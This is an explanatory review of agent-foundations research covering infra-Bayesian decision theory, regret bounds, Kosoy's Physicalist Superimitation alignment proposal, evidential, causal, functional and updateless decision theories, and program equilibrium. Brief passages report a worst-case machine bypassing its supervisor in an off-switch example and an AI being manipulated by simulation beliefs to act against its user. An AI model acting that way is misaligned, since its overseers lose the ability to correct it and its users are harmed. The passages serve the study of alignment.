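After an observation, the agent deletes the possibilities it has ruled out but adds the reward it expected from them to b. If the original chance of a black ball was x, the chance of yellow was 2/3 − x. Guessing black is now worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 for every x. Guessing red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which falls to 1/3 when x is 2/3. The agent therefore still guesses black. If the set has only one member, the method gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

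### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave behind an open box with $1,000. The reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action, which standard reinforcement learning does not allow for. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Brittany Gelb's introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, treats the prediction as part of the worst case. One can imagine an opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, choosing the prediction that is worst for the agent:

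| | Murphy chooses "will take one box" | Murphy chooses "will take both" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | contradiction |
| Agent takes both | contradiction | $1,000 |

A perfect predictor is never wrong, so two of the combinations are impossible. The framework gives them a probability of zero and counts them as no loss to the agent, so Murphy has no reason to choose them. The worst case is then $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. If the agent faces the problem repeatedly and considers this hypothesis among others, it must learn to take one box to have low regret.

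A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks like evidential decision theory with zero probability on mistaken predictions. Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the prediction. The two theories agree here, but they disagree about a blackmailer who can predict the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, because a policy of paying attracts more letters and doesn't make termites less likely.

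In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type. One exception is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the larger one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so ought to get $1 million. But Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent would take both, which leaves the larger box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. The worst case is therefore an empty box whatever the agent would have done with a full one, and the agent has no reason to learn the better policy.

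Gelb's series calls the condition that fails here pseudocausality. Roughly, it rules out problems in which a bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. When the condition holds, the framework's recommendation provably approaches the best possible result over many repetitions. A little noise can also help. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that a wrong prediction goes uncontradicted for 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

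### A proved regret bound

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. In one example, a household robot uses fixed probabilities to model how objects move and sets of probabilities to model how people behave, since people may react to the robot in ways it cannot predict.

In the result closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A possible actions. For each state and action, a hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions over the next state and reward. The environment may use any distribution in the set, and may choose it in response to everything the agent has done so far. Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has a regret of at most about

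√(H² × S³ × A × T)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and at least one hypothesis in the class must be true of the environment. Each hypothesis must also allow some behaviour of the environment under which the agent's expected total reward for the rest of the episode can never exceed 1. Regret here means the shortfall from the best worst-case reward under a true hypothesis, not from the best possible reward. Every episode starts afresh, so traps are not a problem.

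The average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula bounds total regret by √(400,000 × T). Since regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, the bound adds no information until the agent has completed about 400,000 episodes. An earlier bound for a similar setting grew as T^(2/3), which is worse in the long run.

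Part of the method imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis gets an imaginary bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the algorithm's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If its forecasts conflicted with a true hypothesis for too long, that bettor would end up with more than the total, which is impossible. For a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total error of the forecasts is at most about 19, counting a completely wrong forecast as 1, no matter how many rounds there are. An extra bettor, who profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward, keeps them from being too optimistic.

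### Agents that do not put themselves at the centre

AIXI's hypotheses describe the agent's own observations, so AIXI assigns higher probability to worlds in which those observations have a simple explanation. An agent like this in effect assumes that it has a special place in the universe. Physicists instead look for simple laws about particles and fields, even though those laws would be very complicated if written as predictions of what reaches one person's retina.

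This could make a powerful AI easy to manipulate. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to simulate her experiences than his, so Alice will be more inclined than Bob to believe she is in a simulation. Similarly, an AI could come to believe it is in a simulation run by someone who rewards behaviour the AI's user would hate. The user, reasoning from a different viewpoint, would not share this belief.

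In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose agents that do not give themselves a special place in the world. Their hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running. The agent is one of these computations. Its utility depends on which computations run and what they produce, not on what it observes. Two such agents, Alice and Bob, should then agree more often, because a simulation detailed enough to fool Alice would also have to contain Bob, and Bob would consider that he might be in it. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will reach similar beliefs, but she has not proved it.

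### An AI that works out who its user is

Kosoy's alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, builds on this. For every hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. find all the agents among the running computations
2. identify its user among them
3. discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one
4. infer what the user wants.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using the goals of whichever user each hypothesis contains.

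The AI would identify the user by looking for the agent with the closest causal connection to it when it is first switched on. If only one person is in the room, reading the AI's output while a camera records them, that person should have a shorter causal loop with the AI than anyone else. The AI would infer the user's goals only from how they were before it could affect them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want.

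Finding agents and inferring their goals both depend on a measure of how goal-directed a program is. Any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so without restrictions on goals, even a rock would count as goal-directed. Kosoy's measure therefore penalises complicated goals. A goal that merely repeats the behaviour takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so it does not raise the program's score.

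It is unclear whether this measure would find the right goal. Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent determines its goal almost uniquely, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. People are also far from ideal agents, but she replies that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have more or less definite values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though nobody can define it exactly.

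Like an assistance game, Kosoy's proposal has a machine learn a person's goals, but it does not try to make the AI accept correction. She considers that concept unnatural and hard to formalise, and wants a proof that the AI pursues the user's goals according to the user's own beliefs. If the AI infers the wrong goals, the user has the same problem as with Carey's faulty machine, so the proposal depends even more on correct inference than assistance games do. Kosoy calls it informal and fairly speculative.

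### The monotonicity problem

In its original form, infra-Bayesian physicalism only allows goals that obey the monotonicity principle, which means an agent can never consider it bad in itself that a computation runs. If a person's suffering is a computation, the agent cannot prefer a universe without that suffering to an otherwise identical one with it. Most people have that preference, so an AI of this kind could not fully share their values.

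*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that worst-case reasoning produces this result. Suppose an agent can prevent one instance of torture or provide one ice cream, and cares only whether each exists somewhere in the universe. In the worst case, the same torture is already happening elsewhere and nobody is having the ice cream. Preventing the torture would then change nothing, but providing the ice cream would help. An agent that counted every instance separately would still prevent the torture, but the theory would need reworking, because it relies on extra copies counting for less.

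In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this problem the strongest objection and said that every solution she knew of meant accepting a strange philosophical claim. She also suggested that the practical difference might be small, because an AI would have no strong incentive to run the computations its user hates. But an AI trying to predict people accurately could have a good reason to simulate them in detail, including when they suffer.

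She later proposed a solution, and in April 2025 Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which gives new definitions without the requirement. These definitions remove the formal obstacle to goals such as preventing suffering, but they don't show that the AI would infer those goals correctly from a person.

### How cautious is too cautious?

An agent that prepares for the worst might never do anything useful. If a household robot's only hypothesis about people is that they may do anything at any time, almost every plan has the same terrible worst case, so the robot has no reason to prefer cooking dinner to standing still.

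Appel and Kosoy answer that the robot can also consider narrower hypotheses. Suppose people do in fact step aside at least 90% of the time, and the robot's class of hypotheses includes this one. A low-regret agent must then do about as well as the best policy for that hypothesis, so it can take advantage of helpful people without assuming they will always be helpful. This works only if the narrower hypothesis is both in the class and true. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the assumption of realizability without removing it, and its guarantees are valuable only if designers can find sets wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same choice when they use ranges of probabilities in Guaranteed Safe AI.

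A machine that prepares for the worst may still disobey. In the off-switch example, a machine that judged its options by the worst case bypassed a supervisor who might be wrong 40% of the time. Kosoy has conjectured that the worst-case rule is the only one that follows from a set of reasonable axioms, and she thinks proving this would largely settle whether the rule is right. A proof would settle less about safety, because the agent judges the worst case by its own utility function, which may be wrong.

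### From theorems to a working agent

The algorithm behind Appel and Kosoy's bound is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound. The number of states, S, is an even greater obstacle. A room with 100 objects, each in one of two positions, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. The bound grows with the square root of S³, so it would be uninformative until the agent had completed more than 10⁹⁰ episodes.

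Kosoy hopes to solve this with languages that describe a world in terms of its parts and of processes on different timescales. The time an agent needs for planning could then depend on the length of the description instead of the number of states. One such language already allows efficient planning, but finding one that is also easy to learn and rich enough for the real world is still an open problem. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) contains some of her preliminary work towards this. In it, a learner may give several answers at once, and succeeds if at least one is correct and none is predictably wrong. ARIA helped fund both this paper and the one on regret bounds.

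In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corners of each convex set, because the worst case always occurs at a corner. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an uncertain environment and chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

Both tests were stateless, meaning an action did not affect the situations the agent faced later, so they did not test planning, traps or anything from physicalism. The programmers also gave the agent a model of the type of environment it was in. The Newcomb result is a useful check that the code matches the theory, but it does not show that an agent could discover that somebody was predicting it.

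Kosoy plans to finish the theory of agents, turn Physicalist Superimitation into a rigorous toy model, and then replace its unrealistic assumptions one by one before anyone builds the system. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether it would come in time. She says progress is limited mainly by a shortage of competent researchers, because researchers could work on many of the open problems in parallel. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to October 2025 lectures for alignment researchers and a January 2026 call for applicants to work under her.

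## Newcomb's problem and the search for a better decision theory

Infra-Bayesian agents take one box in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have argued about the right answer since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. The two leading accounts of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory, give opposite answers, and critics of each point to another problem where its advice looks foolish. Researchers connected with MIRI have proposed replacing both with theories that treat a decision as the output of a computation. These theories still lack a definition of what would follow if the computation had given a different output.

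### Two answers to one problem

The predictor in the previous section was perfect. Suppose instead that she is right 99% of the time. She has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box and leave the open one, which holds $1,000. Otherwise, she has left the closed box empty. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in it.

Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the options are worth:

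- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The evidential agent takes one box. She would do so even if the predictor were barely better than a coin toss, since taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. If p is the agent's probability that the million is in the box, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal agent takes both.

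Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories side by side. In simplified form, with k standing for facts the agent cannot causally affect, such as the contents of the box, they are:

Evidential: Σ P(k | a) × v(a, k)

Causal: Σ P(k) × v(a, k)

The only difference is whether the agent's choice counts as evidence about k.

People who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this, but says they are rich because the predictor had already put the money in their closed box. He still thinks they choose irrationally, because taking both boxes always gives a person $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone would have.

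An agent who follows causal decision theory and knew about the game in advance would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to taking one box before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that a theory cannot be the correct account of rationality if, by its own standard, people should stop following it. Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency, because only a commitment made before the prediction affects the contents of the box.

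### Buying a box that is probably empty

A causal decision theorist can excuse missing out on a million that was never in the box, but losing his own money is harder to excuse. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys therefore contains the $3 only a quarter of the time, so he can expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. A causal decision theorist buys a box anyway, while an evidential decision theorist declines.

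A causal buyer decides using his beliefs about what the seller predicted yesterday. Suppose he thinks the seller predicted the first box with probability 0.5, the second with 0.4, and no purchase with 0.1. The second box is then full with probability 0.6, so he expects to gain 0.6 × 3 − 1 = $0.80 by buying it. He would also expect a gain under other beliefs. The seller can have predicted at most one of the boxes, so the probabilities that each is full must add up to at least 1, and at least one box must have an expected value of $1.50 or more. Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

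The second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and on Monday he judges that purchase as an outsider would, expecting it to lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

The seller can profit even if he predicts the buyer correctly just 55% of the time, by putting in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still expects one of the boxes to be worth at least $1.05, but the one he chooses is worth about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost against people. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who can read its source code can predict it perfectly.

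In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends causal decision theory. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right, and he attributes that recommendation to a version of the theory that lets the buyer act on beliefs he held before deliberating. In the version Schwarz prefers, an option must still look best at the moment of choice. As the buyer leans towards a box, he should become more confident that it is empty and lean away again, so he stays undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer gets the full box half the time and gains $0.50 on average, while the evidential agent gains nothing.

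If the seller can foresee how the buyer breaks ties, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he could also understand the view that no option is rationally preferable here. That is a weak position for a theory that should apply to computer programs, since a seller with a copy of the program can foresee how it breaks ties.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a causal buyer who judges each option by the worst of several probability distributions. He buys nothing, because each box is probably empty under one of the distributions. But he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so worst-case reasoning alone does not explain why infra-Bayesian agents take only one.

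### Paying for good news

The usual case against evidential theory is a problem philosophers call XOR blackmail, in which the evidential agent pays a blackmailer who asks for $1,000 in a letter. The blackmailer sends the letter only if either the agent's house has termites, which would do $1 million of damage, or the agent will pay, but not both. The name comes from this "exclusive or".

Suppose one house in a hundred has termites and the blackmailer never errs. Someone who always pays gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so her average loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone who always refuses gets the letter only when she has termites, and loses $10,000 on average. Both have termites equally often, so paying does nothing to protect the house and only makes the letter a sign that the house is sound. In an earlier version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*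 (2015), a researcher blackmails a share-trading AI whose source code the researcher can access.

Evidential theorists have a standard defence for some other problems, such as the smoking lesion. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. But an agent who has noticed her urge to smoke already has that evidence, so she may as well smoke. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this defence fails for the letter, because the evidential agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

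Isaacs and Levinstein make the same charge without an extraordinary predictor. Captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red as well. They then erase his memory of the round. John is sure that he decides the same way every time. If he never pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he always pays, he may be looking at a light he rigged himself, so his estimate is between 50% and 90%. Evidential theory therefore tells him to pay, although paying only makes the warning less informative. The argument depends on a disputed view of how people should update their beliefs when they don't know which round they are in.

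### Deciding what a computation returns

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even though neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator, so an agent who imagines deciding differently must also imagine the prediction being different. In the smoking lesion problem, she does not imagine the lesion being different, because the lesion does not compute her decision.

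If F is the agent's decision function and x is what she has observed, she takes the action a with the highest value of

E[v | do(F(x) = a)]

The "do" means that she sets the output of F to a in her model of the world, changes everything that depends on that output, and leaves the rest alone. Causal theory applies the same operation to the physical act, so it leaves the prediction unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, the functional agent calculates the same expected values as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. With the termite letter, changing the output changes the circumstances in which the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

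Functional decision theory recommends a different choice from both causal and evidential decision theory in a problem based on an example of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1 million. Once in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential agent would pay, because paying would neither cause any benefit nor be evidence of one. They therefore can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them to die 99% of the time, and their average loss is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. A functional agent would pay, so the driver rescues her 99% of the time, and her average loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990.

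*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in a leading philosophy journal. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) expresses all three theories as operations on one kind of diagram, which has extra variables for the mechanisms that produce each decision.

### Counterfactual mugging

The functional agent pays the driver when she is already safe. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes a general rule of this. The agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action, using the probabilities she had before she observed anything:

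choose the policy π with the highest Σ P(o | π) × v(o)

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have given him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent knows it. Causal and evidential agents keep their money, because they can no longer win anything. The updateless agent compares the policies' expected values before the toss. Paying on tails is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so she hands over the $100.

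Yudkowsky's first attempt at such a theory, timeless decision theory, treated a decision as the output of a computation but updated on observations. An agent following it would refuse to pay, and MIRI calls that updating a mistake. Functional decision theory corrects this by having the agent use an observation to identify which output of F she is choosing, while leaving her probabilities unchanged. If those probabilities come from before the toss, she pays too.

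Updateless and functional decision theory differ in how much they commit to. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin, with "even" as heads and "odd" as tails, and the agent has already calculated that the digit is odd. To pay, she must choose as if it might still have been even, although it is odd in every possible world. Strongly updateless theories require this, so they also need a rule for which mathematical facts she should treat as unknown. MIRI describes functional theory as a broader category that makes fewer philosophical commitments than updateless theory. Functional theory leaves the choice of those facts to whoever supplies the agent's probabilities.

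### What would count as a result

The most useful result would be a definition of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output it does not give. An ordinary counterfactual describes a consistent world with different physical facts. But if F(x) is "one box", a world in which F(x) is "both boxes" is as impossible as one in which 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Functional decision theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already has a diagram of what depends on F. Statisticians know how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

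Another result would be a theorem that some decision theory does at least as well as every rival. This cannot hold for all problems, because a predictor could pay $1 million to anyone who uses a particular rival. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim superiority only for fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior. They have not found a fair problem on which functional decision theory does worse than a rival, but they have neither proved that none exists nor defined fairness precisely enough for a proof. It would also be progress to prove that there is no satisfactory definition of logical counterfactuals, or that no theory is best even on fair problems.

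*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), a paper by a statistician, contains a theorem of this general type. Sjölander complains that philosophers say a theory gets a case right without defining good performance, and he quotes Joyce, a causal theorist, and Levinstein and Soares doing so. He measures a theory by how a population would fare if somebody enforced it on every member. With certain assumptions, he proves that under the best theory, each agent maximises her own counterfactual utility according to her own model of the world. Such a measure makes the argument clearer, but it can also determine the answer. One-boxing earns more if people adopt a theory before Newcomb's predictor examines them, and two-boxing earns more if they adopt it afterwards.

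*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) discusses a different approach, in which evidential and causal agents come to agree on Newcomb problems because deliberating changes their beliefs about their own choices.

### The five-and-ten problem

It is tempting to avoid logical counterfactuals by having an agent prove ordinary "if" statements about itself. Suppose a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own code, and it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". When it finds one, it takes the note with the higher number. Now consider this statement, S:

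"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

S looks false, but in formal logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose also that the search is in such an order that the program would find a proof of S, if there is one, before a proof of any competing statement. The program can then reason as follows:

1. If S has a proof, I will find it and take the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
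2. I will then get $5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. I will not take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.

According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the $5. The program makes no logical error, and because it never takes the $10, it never gets evidence that its reason was bad.

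A known patch makes the program first look for a proof that it will not take a particular note, and take that note if it finds such a proof. The program can then no longer prove step 1, because it cannot prove that the new rule won't apply. But the patch only keeps the program from proving too early what it will choose, and does not define what would have happened if the program had chosen otherwise. MIRI considers proof-based decision theories useful toy models that nobody recommends following.

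Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential agent who can take $1 or $100 and is nearly certain that she will take the $1. In her experience, she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has struck her brain, and then she needs a $1,000 check-up. She expects taking the $100 to leave her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Logical induction assigns sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, but according to MIRI it is not clear how to derive expected utilities from it for scenarios that contradict logic.

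### Choosing a certain loss

The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* because many people in the online rationality community took the theory seriously while academic decision theorists mostly ignored it. In his best-known example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor expected the agent to take the right-hand one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb, and the predictor left a note saying she expected the agent to take the right-hand box.

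Under functional decision theory, she should take the bomb. An agent with that policy meets a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and saves $100 in all the others. Even if her life were worth $10²⁰, the risk of death would cost her a hundredth of a cent on average.

MacAskill's argument has two premises. The first is that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one with the better outcome. The second is that this agent does know, and it follows that she should pay the $100. Functional theorists reject the first premise. They say that it treats what she sees as fixed, when it depends on what she would do on seeing it. One could also dispute the second premise. If the predictor worked by simulating the agent, the agent reading the note may be the simulation, and by going left she would keep the bomb out of the real agent's box.

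*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* defends refusing a blackmailer in a similar way. The victim first makes her decision in the blackmailer's prediction, where refusing almost always prevents the threat. But whether she should refuse depends on how often he mispredicts. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1 million of damage, and normally threatens only people he expects to pay. If he mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an agent following functional decision theory refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, so she pays.

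MacAskill can accept that it is often best to be an agent who follows functional decision theory, but he denies that this makes each of that agent's actions rational. If a demon tortured rational people, it would be better to be irrational, but irrational actions would not become rational. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a decision theory should evaluate actions or the agent's whole way of choosing. MacAskill's answer is very hard to resist for someone advising a person who is looking at a bomb, but functional decision theory gives a better answer for someone writing the agent's program before the predictor examines it.

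### Fairness and the unlucky son

Causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor punishes rational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she punishes people who take two boxes, whatever their reasons, and that anyone can avoid the punishment by predictably taking one.

Schwarz tests this with a man who wonders whether to have children. Suppose his life would be worth 10 without children, 4 with them, and 0 if he had never existed. His father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the son follows it too, he reasons that if the theory recommended having no children, his father would have had none and he would never have been born. He therefore has children and gets 4. A causal theorist with the same father remains childless and gets 10. The son does worse by following functional theory, and its advice also seems strange because he already exists.

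Defenders reply that the comparison is unfair, since the causal son benefits from having a father who did not share his theory. If every father reasons like his son, the functional son still gets 4, but the causal son is never born and gets 0. The complaint is reasonable, but Schwarz can also make it about Newcomb's problem, where the causal agent finds an empty box because of how she reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a related difficulty. A game could penalise anyone who acts like a stored copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT). The penalty depends only on behaviour, so the game meets the informal definition of fairness, yet an FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is unfair to the FDT agent, but they don't yet have a general way to convert it into an equivalent game for another theory.

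### Which computations are the same?

Functional decision theory also requires a way to tell what counts as an instance of the agent's decision function. MacAskill imagines two calculators, one of which shows its results with what looks like a minus sign. The calculators agree only if the people who built the second one use that sign for positive numbers. Its circuits alone don't determine which function it computes. He argues that there is likewise no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

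Many predictors would not run the agent's decision procedure. One might fill the closed box for everyone from a certain country because people there usually take one box. This is only a correlation, as in the lesion case, so an agent following functional decision theory should take both boxes. Now suppose the predictor gradually adds more detail about how each person thinks. At some point the recommendation has to switch to taking one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change in the predictor's method could matter so much.

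Part of the answer is that the predictor does not need to run the same program. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe the theory, the output of the agent's procedure only has to influence the prediction somehow. If that influence comes in degrees, a gradual change in the predictor would gradually change the expected values. The agent's choice could still switch at a threshold, but that can happen under any theory that compares expected values. However, this answer assumes we can measure how strongly a prediction depends on an abstract function, which requires the missing definition of logical counterfactuals. Schwarz therefore considers functional theory an underdeveloped sketch and doubts that anyone can spell it out properly.

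### More puzzles than before

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that updateless theory was on the right track. He thought it had mainly revealed how puzzling decision theory is, and that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting it that way. In one of his puzzles, 90% of the agents in a population are updateless and 10% are causal. They meet in random pairs, and nobody knows which kind the other is. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The updateless agents cooperate, because they all decide alike, and earn 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 on average. The causal agents defect and earn an average of 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $901,000.

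An updateless agent could not gain by defecting, since the others like her would defect too. Yet updateless agents end up poorer than the causal agents around them, even though their theory is supposed to make them rich and the game's payoffs depend only on what people do.

Dai also pointed out that updateless theory cannot account for ordinary selfishness. A person who is about to be duplicated may want both copies to do well, but afterwards each copy will care mostly about itself, and no policy chosen in advance can satisfy both. People also cannot inspect their own source code to find out whose decisions resemble theirs.

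Abram Demski, who works on the theory of trust between agents, published a defence of updateless theory in 2026. He defines a decision problem as a procedure that can query what an agent would do in various situations, but cannot read its code, and that then returns an outcome. This captures much of what Yudkowsky and Soares meant by fairness. He also requires the agent's beliefs to match what happens when that agent faces the problem. The smoking lesion fails this test for causal agents, because they all smoke and their smoking gives no evidence about whether they have the lesion. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes passes, and the agents who leave the $1,000 behind when they see the million earn more on average.

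Demski rejects MacAskill's compromise between judging actions and judging policies. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, an agent who would refuse to pay once in the city defeats its own earlier attempt to be rescued from the desert. He does allow someone to decline to pay in counterfactual mugging if she cares only about the world in which the coin actually landed tails.

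He also concedes that updateless theory picks out the best way to choose in each problem of his kind only if somebody supplies the prior probabilities, and that no single prior is right for every problem. Evidential agents need only their present beliefs, and causal agents need those and a causal diagram, but an updateless agent has to remember or invent what she would have believed before she knew anything, including which mathematical truths she would have known.

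## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

The updateless agents in Dai's puzzle ended up poorer because they could not tell which of the others were causal agents. Programs that can read each other's source code have a way to find out, so they can limit their cooperation to programs that will cooperate back. Researchers have proved clear theorems about such programs, which is rare in this field.

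The standard test is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, and receive these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

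In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium. But if one player adds a comment to the code, or writes it in Python while the other uses C++, both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

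### Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent is written. Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs because any program can be encoded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

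Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen consider whether the two would cooperate got it wrong at first, himself included. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also made the program in the five-and-ten problem take the $5. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic or any system that extends it proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

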